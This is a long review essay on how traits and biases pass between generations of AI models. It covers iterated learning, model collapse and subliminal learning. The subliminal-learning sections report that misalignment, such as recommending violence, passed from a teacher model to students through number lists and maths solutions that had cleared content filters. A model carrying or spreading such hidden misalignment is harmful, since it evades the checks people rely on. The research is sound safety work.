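The French anthropologist Dan Sperber presented a related view of culture in *Explaining Culture* (1996). He argued that people usually reconstruct ideas from partial evidence rather than copy them. The reconstructions tend to shift towards forms that are easy to remember, easy to understand or useful in the circumstances, which Sperber called attractors. A folk tale can stay recognisable for centuries because listeners who hear a garbled version repair it in much the same way, even if none of them could repeat it word for word.

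The rival picture is the meme, which Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 as a unit of culture that people copy from brain to brain much as cells copy genes. Borg and colleagues point out that cultural evolution does not need such strict copying. If people copy faithfully apart from random errors, nothing makes chains that start in different places converge, and chains that start together will drift apart as errors accumulate. Under attraction, the errors are biased in the same direction, so separate chains converge. A Bayesian prior is one possible source of this bias, though Sperber's attractors also include the effects of people's surroundings.

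When small neural networks pass a language down through generations, a modest preference in individual learners can become a general property of the language. Words such as "some" and "every" are monotone, which means, for example, that if some dogs bark loudly, then some dogs bark. Linguists have proposed that simple words of this kind are monotone in all human languages, and networks find monotone meanings a little easier to learn than others. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik passed meanings through 300 generations of ten networks each. The meanings started out random and became monotone.

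### Language models join the chain

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues made the first formal link between iterated learning and language models. They argued that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, approximates a Bayesian update. They then proved that, under their assumptions, a chain of models that share a prior ends up at a peak of that prior. This is a stronger claim than convergence to the prior itself, because it means that a hypothesis with only a slight initial advantage can take over completely. It also goes beyond Griffiths and Kalish, whose two-language case shows that learners who choose the most probable hypothesis can end up evenly split, so much of the support for the claim has to come from the experiments.

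Their main experiment used a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. A model saw a few examples, stated a rule for which objects worked, and used the rule to write examples for the next model. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This was irrelevant to the puzzle, but over the generations models became more likely to adopt rules in which the screen did nothing. The effect developed faster with stronger hints and was weaker when the examples gave more evidence against the bias. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, which are now old.

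In another test, models invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples. When only four of the 20 spelled common words, about 94% of the acronyms spelled common words by the end. When the researchers let only uncommon acronyms through to the next generation, the share ended at 25%. They treat such filtering as a separate phase, in which some test removes hypotheses that don't work. Filtering also improved accuracy. In the light puzzle, one version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples without filtering, and 7.7 when an outside program checked each rule.

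Ren and colleagues also tested training that changes the weights. They took a small Llama 2 model through repeated rounds in which it wrote answers, another model ranked them for helpfulness, and the first model trained on the ranking. Its answers grew steadily longer. Instructing the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited this growth, though too strong an instruction made the answers less helpful. The researchers interpreted the growth as amplification of a bias the model already had. But the ranking model may also have favored long answers, in which case some of the growth came from selection, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

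Meanwhile, other researchers had borrowed a method from psychology. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce a story from memory, gave each version to the next person, and watched how the story changed. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield did much the same with ChatGPT in 2023, using stories from earlier experiments on people. Like people, the model tended to keep certain kinds of content, including threats, negative events, social information and details that fitted gender stereotypes. Jérémy Perez and colleagues then used longer chains and more models, and found that texts moved towards attractors more strongly when the task was open-ended, such as continuing a story, than when the model only had to rephrase a text.

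These chains are mostly of historical interest now, because developers have replaced the models. They also involved no training, so they trace a lineage of texts, not models. Later studies examine whose preferences the text comes to reflect. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study in which people and language models developed an artificial language together, argues that text passed repeatedly through models slowly takes on a form that suits models rather than people.

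### Ten generations of retraining

Model collapse, in which models lose rare content, looks like an obvious case for this theory. *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a 2024 letter to *Nature* by Smith, Kirby, Griffiths and colleagues, made the connection. The most direct test so far is Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026).

The researchers used two open models with about seven billion weights each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages from short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on those passages. They ran this restarted lineage for ten generations and repeated every condition five times.

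Between generations they applied one of three filters. The first kept every passage, the second kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. This third filter was meant to stand in for the need to be understood, as deleting ambiguous scenes had in Kirby's second experiment.

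Their main measure was compositionality, on which they compared many pairs of sentences. If sentences with similar meanings also tend to have similar grammatical structures, the score is high. Human text scored 0.43. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting text) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
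| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31. Random filtering made no significant difference, while filtering for quality kept the score above its starting value. Mistral's score also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, and then fell to 0.34. Narrower bottlenecks made compositionality peak earlier. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, the peak came at generation 1 or 2.

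Other properties of the unfiltered text changed in only one direction. LLaMA-2's active vocabulary fell from about 28,000 words to 14,000. Verbs became more regular in English, German and Turkish. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3, while the much more common "went" lasted until generation 10. Among 50 types of grammatical construction, the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared early, while plain subject-verb-object sentences survived.

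### Is the rise and fall a sign of culture?

According to Guo and colleagues, the rise and fall in compositionality distinguishes their theory from a generic account of collapse, which predicts decline from the start. The cultural account predicts that compression, the pressure to be easy to learn, will first make language more systematic and then make it degenerate, because there is no pressure to be understood.

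A more mundane explanation is that the first few rounds tidied up messy starting text. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text in which every verb and sentence pattern was regular. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The five unfiltered runs on ordinary text ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 could be variation between runs. Tidying could account for most of the larger rise, from 0.41 to 0.47, in the ordinary text.

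The rise and fall does not follow from the convergence proof either. In the two-hypothesis chain, the probability of A moves steadily towards 0.7. With more hypotheses, a chain could become more compositional before ending up less so, but the theory does not require this. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the steady amplification in Ren and colleagues' theory does not predict their own result. They base their prediction on an additional idea, the trade-off between being learnable and being understood. A purely statistical explanation could be similar, with sampling removing the odd sentences first and useful variety later.

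The filters are better evidence that something beyond the amount of data matters, because the random filter and the quality filter discarded the same share of passages. A different scoring model, Flan-T5-XL, gave almost the same final result, 0.47, so the students were probably not just imitating the scorer's style. But choosing good passages is selection, and an engineer would expect it to help even without knowing about iterated learning. Guo and colleagues concede that their scorer only grades text, whereas a listener would take part in a conversation.

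The evidence for attraction is more persuasive. Runs in the same condition became more alike over the ten generations, whereas random copying errors should have driven them apart. Ordinary and artificial starting texts also led to nearly the same final compositionality, 0.31 and 0.33. However, the unfiltered score was still falling by about 0.02 a generation at the end, and the researchers' estimates of when the chain would settle range from generation 17 to about generation 30. The two scores may therefore have been similar only temporarily, as they fell.

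Another limitation is that both models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, and the researchers say their findings need checking on larger ones. They measured compositionality only in English, and they describe the parallel between fine-tuning and Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a proof. The paper also reports that context-dependent constructions disappeared first, then word-form patterns such as the passive, then basic syntax, but the order predicted in an appendix reverses the last two.

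A deeper difficulty is knowing what a language model's prior is. Guo and colleagues suggest that the text at generation 10 reveals it. But if the prior is inferred from the end point, any end point would fit the theory. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem in the light puzzle by planting a known bias and watching it grow. Researchers could run an equivalent test on retrained models. Before the chain begins, they would measure how readily a base model picks up each of several habits from a fixed number of examples, then use those measurements to predict which habits will remain ten generations later.

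## The case that machine learning explains the effects without biology

A machine-learning engineer could accept every experiment described so far and still think that two ordinary processes, sampling and optimisation, fully explain the results without biology. In sampling, a model writes a finite amount of text, so some of what it could have written never appears. In optimisation, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make that text more likely.

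Machine learning alone seems enough to explain the goblins, since the habit could come from a reward that favoured them and fine-tuning on the resulting answers. Griffiths and Kalish's term "prior" refers to what engineers call inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others. Even subliminal learning has a proposed explanation of this kind, in which the teacher's data shift the student's internal activity in a fixed direction, known as a steering vector.

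The sceptic's best evidence is model collapse, because here the theory gives exact numbers.

### How a lineage loses information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical error arises because each generation is trained on only a finite sample of what the previous one could produce. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true pattern however much data it gets, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour certain solutions even with unlimited data.

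Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose each model only counts the words in its training text and writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random with those frequencies. A rare word may not appear in one of these texts. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Eventually only one word remains. The chance that a given word is the one that remains equals its share of the original text.

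Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. Each model generated continuations of passages from the articles, and the next model trained on those continuations. Later models predicted real text less well, though the decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

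The researchers had generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable wording and may have made the loss worse. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the test with ordinary random sampling and no human text in the prompts. Every generation restarted from the same pretrained weights. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations. When 30% of each training set was fresh human text, perplexity levelled off at 56.

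### Refitting a bell curve

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with numbers in place of text. We draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of its width). We calculate their mean and variance, draw $n$ new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat.

The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the numbers lie closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The estimate therefore comes out too small, and the expected shortfall is $\sigma^2/n$:

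$$\mathrm{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

After $t$ generations, the expected variance is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)^t$. With $n = 100$ and $t = 100$, it is $0.99^{100}\sigma^2$, or about 37% of the original.

Statisticians have a standard correction, which is to divide by $n - 1$ instead of $n$. The estimate is then right on average, and the expected variance never changes. Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected version in their proof, and found that the variance of each lineage still goes to zero. The reason is that each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The factors 1.5 and 0.5 also average 1, but applying one after the other leaves only 0.75. Most lineages shrink, and a few very wide ones hold up the average. For $n = 100$:

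| Generations | Average variance, dividing by $n$ | Median lineage, dividing by $n$ | Average variance, dividing by $n-1$ | Median lineage, dividing by $n-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 100% | 13% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that what happens to a single lineage is a more useful guide than the average over many, because a company trains one series of language models and cannot afford to train many.

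*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the number of samples in each generation. The number of generations before a word disappears grows with the number of times it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

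Statistical error should therefore cause very slow losses in a large dataset, except among the rarest items. Yet Guo and colleagues' models lost half their vocabulary and much of their compositionality in ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Nucleus sampling, a routine setting used to generate the text, may be part of the explanation. It restricts the choice of each word to the most likely candidates, here those that together account for 95% of the probability. This removed some rare wording from each generation's text before the next model was trained on it.

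The training procedure also has an effect, which Gilestro measured by comparing small networks with a simulation of pure sampling. Two networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the simulation because they assigned some probability to items that were not in their training data. A network that generates images lost variety faster because it concentrated on the most common items. Adding one adjustable bias to the simulation reproduced each result.

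Such a bias could also explain why Guo and colleagues' runs grew more alike, which sampling alone would not. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 bell-curve lineages, the lineages' means settled in different places. Guo and colleagues' runs shared a network, a training method and sampling settings, so any bias in these would have pushed every run in the same direction. This is a mechanical description of what Sperber called attraction, and the two accounts do not conflict.

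### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each generation's data replace the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, let the data accumulate instead. They analysed linear regression, in which each model learns a weighted sum of its inputs from noisy answers produced by the model before it. If $C$ is the expected error of the first model, the error of model $t$ is:

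$$E_{\text{replace}} = C\,t \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C \approx 1.64\,C$$

When each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds its full share of noise. When the data accumulate instead, the newest data make up only $1/i$ of the pool at generation $i$, so their noise moves the model $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error from this noise therefore stays below 1.65 times the first generation's, however many generations there are.

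Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the earlier data with synthetic stories, and stayed level or fell when they added the synthetic stories to the earlier data. Since adding stories also gives a model more data, they tried replacing the earlier data with a fully synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. Error still rose, though more slowly. The benefit of accumulation was weaker for image models, where error on a set of faces still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

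Other image experiments had worse results. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. Quality collapsed within about six rounds, even when data accumulated from one round to the next. When 90% of the images in each round were real, a standard measure of the distance from the original pictures still doubled. The guidance scale, which sets how strictly the generator follows a prompt, had the biggest influence. High values produced garish, repetitive pictures and low values produced blurry ones. In a range between them, quality declined much more slowly.

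Some of the disagreement is about what counts as model collapse. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who built the model called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, argues that the most alarming forecasts assume developers throw away all their old data, which they do not. But Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

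More recent theoretical work is mostly about how much outside information a lineage needs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another, and finds that a model can avoid collapse on purely synthetic data if its sources are themselves stable. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) returned to the bell curve and let real and synthetic numbers accumulate in one unlabelled pool. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. Convergence is as fast as possible when less than half of each batch is synthetic, but above half it slows and can become arbitrarily slow. The proof covers only bell curves, though their tests on an image generator showed a similar pattern.

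Old data preserve rare content because every later model is trained on them again, and they would preserve an unwanted trait in the same way.

### Where the biological mapping breaks down

In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann argued that an animal's germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, are isolated from the rest of its body, so changes to the body during life do not reach the offspring. He cut the tails off mice for five generations, and their pups still grew normal tails. Mammals have a further barrier, because they erase most DNA methylation shortly after fertilisation and again in the embryo's own germ cells. Much of the debate over epigenetic inheritance in mammals is about how a mark could get past both barriers, which is why the agouti mouse attracted so much attention.

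Models have no germline. Training changes the same weights that a developer later copies, so a copy includes everything the model has learned. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, each child model began with the skills its parent had acquired. Gilestro points out that this is the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected. The apparent rarity of transgenerational epigenetic inheritance in mammals therefore gives no reason to expect that traits will rarely pass between models.

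A restarted lineage looks a little more like an animal lineage, since it discards whatever the last model's weights acquired. But the developer chooses to restart it and can choose differently for the next release. The developer can also restore the exact base model years later and rerun the whole lineage with one thing changed. Biologists come close when they revive frozen bacteria or mouse embryos, but they cannot reproduce every condition of the original experiment.

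Parentage is another problem. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) traces descent through weights, and its family trees give every fine-tuned model exactly one parent. But the same model's training data may come from thousands of people and an unknown number of models. The Price equation can handle many parents if we know how much each contributed, but nobody knows this for text from the web.

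Developers also choose data for a purpose. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and even a breeder has to wait for a promising variant to appear. A developer who wants a model to mention goblins can order examples that do, as Zhao and colleagues did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used ideas from evolutionary biology to study 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Related models resembled each other, but their traits also changed in consistent directions, for example from many languages towards English only. The study took these traits from the models' published descriptions, and developers' preferences could easily account for the trend.

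Finally, researchers have not agreed on what counts as a generation. It is a round of training in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but the release of a new model in part of Le's theory. The choice affects any estimate of how much of a trait is retained per generation. If a trait keeps 90% of its strength in each round of training, and a company runs ten rounds between releases, only about 35% remains from one release to the next.

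### The same argument about culture

Researchers who study human culture have already debated much of this. In 2012 Nicolas Claidière and Jean-Baptiste André called the analogy between the transmission of genes and culture "questionable" in the title of a paper. The psychologist Liane Gabora goes further in *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018). She argues that vertical transmission, from parent to offspring, requires a self-assembly code, a set of instructions like DNA from which an organism builds a copy of itself. Culture has no such code, so a song that a child learns from its mother is as much an acquired trait as one learned from a stranger.

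Gabora objects to borrowing from population genetics to explain culture because natural selection takes many generations, while an organism can acquire a new trait almost at once. Selection can explain biological evolution only because nearly all acquired traits are lost when an organism dies. In culture they are kept, so the faster process overwhelms selection. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi replied that viruses cannot copy themselves without a host either, and that early RNA-based life may have lacked DNA's copying machinery. Gabora answered that this only shows that the standard theory fits some of biology badly too.

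Model weights fall between Gabora's categories. A computer copies them from parent to offspring more faithfully than any cell copies DNA, but the weights are acquired through training. Gabora's argument counts against any model of AI lineages that tracks only selection, but not against the Price equation, whose transmission term includes every difference between parents and offspring, whatever the cause.

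Two systems can share mathematics without sharing a mechanism, which is the general reply to all these disanalogies. Gilestro showed that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output follows the Wright-Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Diversity, defined as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, is multiplied by $(1 - 1/n)$ each generation, exactly as the expected variance of the bell curve is. The result requires finite samples, but not DNA, a germline or mating.

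A sceptic can accept this and draw the opposite conclusion. If the result requires only finite samples, it belongs to statistics, and biologists just found it first. Suresh and colleagues derived the loss of rare words without mentioning genes.

### A test for useful comparisons

A comparison with biology or culture is useful if it yields a prediction or measurement that the machine-learning account had not already supplied. Applying this test is a practical way to settle such arguments case by case. Renaming model collapse "genetic drift" fails the test. An analogy fitted to known results also fails, unless it goes on to predict something else.

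Guo and colleagues applied a version of this test to their own five predictions. They labelled two as merely confirmatory, because any gradual amplification of bias would produce them, and two as partly distinctive. They considered only the fifth, the rise and fall of compositionality, unique to the cultural theory, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Gilestro's use of population genetics to explain the effect of real data is partly successful. A few immigrants in each generation can keep a small population diverse, and the effect depends on their number rather than their share of the population. By the same formula, a lineage that adds $m$ real examples to a much larger synthetic set in each generation should keep a fraction $2m/(2m+1)$ of its original diversity. One real example keeps two-thirds and ten keep 95%, however large the synthetic set. Machine-learning researchers had already noticed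 that the number of real examples predicts collapse better than their share does. The formula added an estimate of the remaining diversity, although an image network needed about twice as much real data as the simulation behind it.

Le's work has a stronger claim. Theories of collapse usually assume that facts don't change, but theories of social learning also cover copies that were once accurate but are now outdated. Le measured how well lineages retained facts in an unchanging artificial world. Le then used those measurements, and the rate at which facts changed in other worlds, to predict how often models there would give outdated answers. For all but the most frequently mentioned facts, the predictions were off by an average of about two percentage points.

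Comparing training data to epigenetic marks has not yet produced such a prediction. The biologists' rule about direct exposure is more promising because it identifies which model to test, the first one trained without the original reward or instruction.

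## What must hold for a trait to pass to the next model

In experiments on subliminal learning, the student never receives the teacher's instruction, and its training text doesn't mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described the first well-known experiment. It reported that a preference for owls could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, but only when both models had the same base. Other groups have since tested this and several other conditions, most of which have turned out to be less strict than they first seemed.

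### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the full account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They made a teacher from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, by giving it a system prompt that told it to love owls and think about them all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. A filter discarded every answer that broke the format, leaving only answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of these answers, going through them ten times.

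Finally, the researchers asked the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 ways. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, had named owls 12% of the time before training and named them more than 60% of the time afterwards. Results were similar for four other animals and five kinds of tree. When the researchers asked for stories or set multiple-choice questions instead, the shift was weaker, and a few students did not show it.

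Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Numbers from a teacher with no special prompt produced no comparable shift, so training on numbers is not enough. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred another animal did not become more likely to choose owls, and often became less likely to. The student also lost about four percentage points on a broad test of knowledge, but this small loss could hardly explain why each student moved towards its own teacher's favourite.

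The same method also passed on misalignment. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code becomes misaligned well beyond coding, for example recommending violence in reply to harmless questions. Cloud and colleagues made such a teacher from the larger GPT-4.1 and had it write numbers. They removed any answer containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. Students of two other teachers, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, did so less than 1% of the time.

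Traits also passed through more realistic data than number lists. Preferences for animals and trees passed through short Python programs, even after GPT-4.1 had checked each program for subtle references to the teacher's favourite. Misalignment passed through step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and that GPT-4.1 judged harmless. This removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

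### The student has to train on the data

Cloud and colleagues put the training examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt and then asked for its favourite animal. Its answers did not reliably shift towards the teacher's favourite, even with the whole dataset in the prompt. A model asked to identify the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance. If the numbers had hinted at owls in some way that the filters missed, a model should have been able to detect the hints when it read them. In Ren and colleagues' light puzzle, a bias did pass down a chain of prompts without any training, but that bias was in the meaning of the text.

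A hint with a general meaning should also work on other models. The researchers tried every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o as teacher and student, using only animals for which both models could pass a preference to copies of themselves. The preference passed reliably between copies of the same model, but the only different models it passed between were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. An OpenAI developer said in an interview that these two share an initialisation (the weights from which training starts), while the mini and nano versions do not. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, mostly failed to influence each other.

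### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared start. A model with two weights shows how it works.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, and a larger first weight means a stronger trait. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Training then changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T = (0.1, 0)$, which strengthens the trait. The student is trained to imitate the teacher's output on the input $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, which was chosen without regard to the trait.

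The teacher's output on this input has changed by 0.1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.06, so that is the student's error. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate (step size) of 1, the student moves by:

$$\Delta_S = (\Delta_T \cdot x)\,x = 0.06 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.036,\ 0.048)$$

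The student has picked up 0.036 of the teacher's 0.1 in the first weight. It has also changed its second weight, which the teacher never did. The product of the two moves shows whether they point in the same general direction:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = (\Delta_T \cdot x)^2 = 0.0036$$

A square cannot be negative, so no input can make the student move against the teacher's change. In this example, the distance between their weights falls from 0.1 to 0.08. If the student then trained on a second input, (0.8, −0.6), its weights would match the teacher's exactly.

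However, the square can be zero. The teacher's training does not change its output on the input (0, 1), because that input does not use the first weight. The student therefore has no error to correct and learns nothing. Here the teacher's change is orthogonal, or at right angles, to everything the data can reveal. Cloud and colleagues expect this to happen in practice only if someone designs the training that way.

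Over a small enough step, real networks behave almost linearly, so the theorem covers any network whose outputs change smoothly with its weights. The teacher takes one small step to reduce some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls. The student starts from the same weights and takes one step to imitate the teacher on any data. That loss then falls for the student too, unless the two weight updates are exactly orthogonal.

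The guarantee fails if the student starts from a different point than the teacher. Suppose the teacher again moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), but the student starts at (0, 0.5). On the input (0.6, 0.8), the teacher's output is 0.06 and the student's is 0.40, an error of −0.34. The student moves by (−0.204, −0.272), so the trait gets weaker. Most of the error comes from the models' different starting points and would exist even if the teacher had never changed.

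One could subtract that old difference by training a second student on the unchanged teacher's outputs. That student would move by (−0.24, −0.32), and the gap between the two students would be (0.036, 0.048), the same as before. So in a linear model, the trait's contribution can still be recovered. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because the same weight can have different functions in two networks that started differently.

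The theorem gives the direction of a small step but not the size of its effect on behaviour. With an input of (0.1, 0.995), the student's first weight would rise by only 0.001, which is in the right direction but probably too little to notice. The experiments also differ from the theorem because students take thousands of steps instead of one and train on filtered, sampled text rather than the teacher's full probabilities. In the main owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, so its weights never changed, although a teacher fine-tuned to prefer an animal gave similar results.

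Cloud and colleagues used a small network that recognises handwritten digits to stay closer to the theory. They gave it 50 spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student then learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards the student could classify digits fairly accurately, though it had not been trained on any digits or labels. This worked if the two networks had the same starting weights. It also worked to a lesser extent, even with a different architecture, if the student had first learned to imitate the spare outputs the teacher gave before its training. A company that distils one model into another might therefore unintentionally create some of the necessary match.

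### Which numbers carry the preference?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or numbers. In 2025 Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that some tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number, such as 087, more likely. The teacher would then write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to write 087 would become more likely to write "owl".

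Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still passed when they excluded entangled tokens. They traced the effect to what they called divergence tokens. If an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher continued the same list, they would write the same next token at most positions and different ones at a few. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left those few positions out of the student's training.

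How much the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers and found a much weaker effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random using only those frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, and two variants of it, and 5–36% in four models from another family, OLMo.

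### A constant push inside the model

Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is, but not why a few altered numbers make a student prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation based on steering vectors in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as talking about cats.

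Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the system prompt "You love cats" caused in the teacher model's activations, and the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers caused in the student's. The two shifts became steadily more alike over training, while the shift in students trained on neutral numbers bore little resemblance to the teacher's. On this account, the prompt acts on the teacher roughly like a constant push, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The easiest way for the student to reproduce those numbers is to learn the same push, which is still present when someone later asks the student about animals.

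The researchers tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the learned shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference. The rest remained, so they do not claim that one vector explains everything.

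This account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students generally learned the preferences whose vector could push the original model towards naming the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and students did not learn those preferences. Students learned to imitate even random vectors, but those vectors have no recognisable meaning, so the result would not be called a trait. However, Tang and colleagues found that in their small models, the vector's effectiveness no longer helped to predict what would pass after they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

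Different models represent the same concept with different activations, which would explain why one model's numbers have little effect on a different model. Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's own vector helped it predict another model's numbers. OLMo's vector made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report some further support in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, using models that handle both text and images. They trained students on number lists, then attached them to an image generator to interpret the user's requests. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but preferences for colours or styles did not come through. One constant component of the change in the student accounted for much of the shift in its image representations.

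### Adapters and the artefact dispute

Most experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter in their place. For each table of weights $W_0$ it learns two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter can adjust only 64,000.

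Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists, using LoRA adapters of many ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both were weaker at higher and lower ranks, and both disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unreliable way for traits to spread.

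Whether a student showed the trait also depended heavily on the prompt. Students trained with a rank of 8 on numbers from a wolf-loving model, under the system prompt "You are ChatGPT", named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt. Under Qwen's default prompt they did so 1% of the time, compared with 9% before any training. The goblin habits that Zhao and colleagues trained into small models also sometimes appeared mostly under one prompt. A developer who tested the wolf student only under Qwen's default prompt would think that the trait had not passed.

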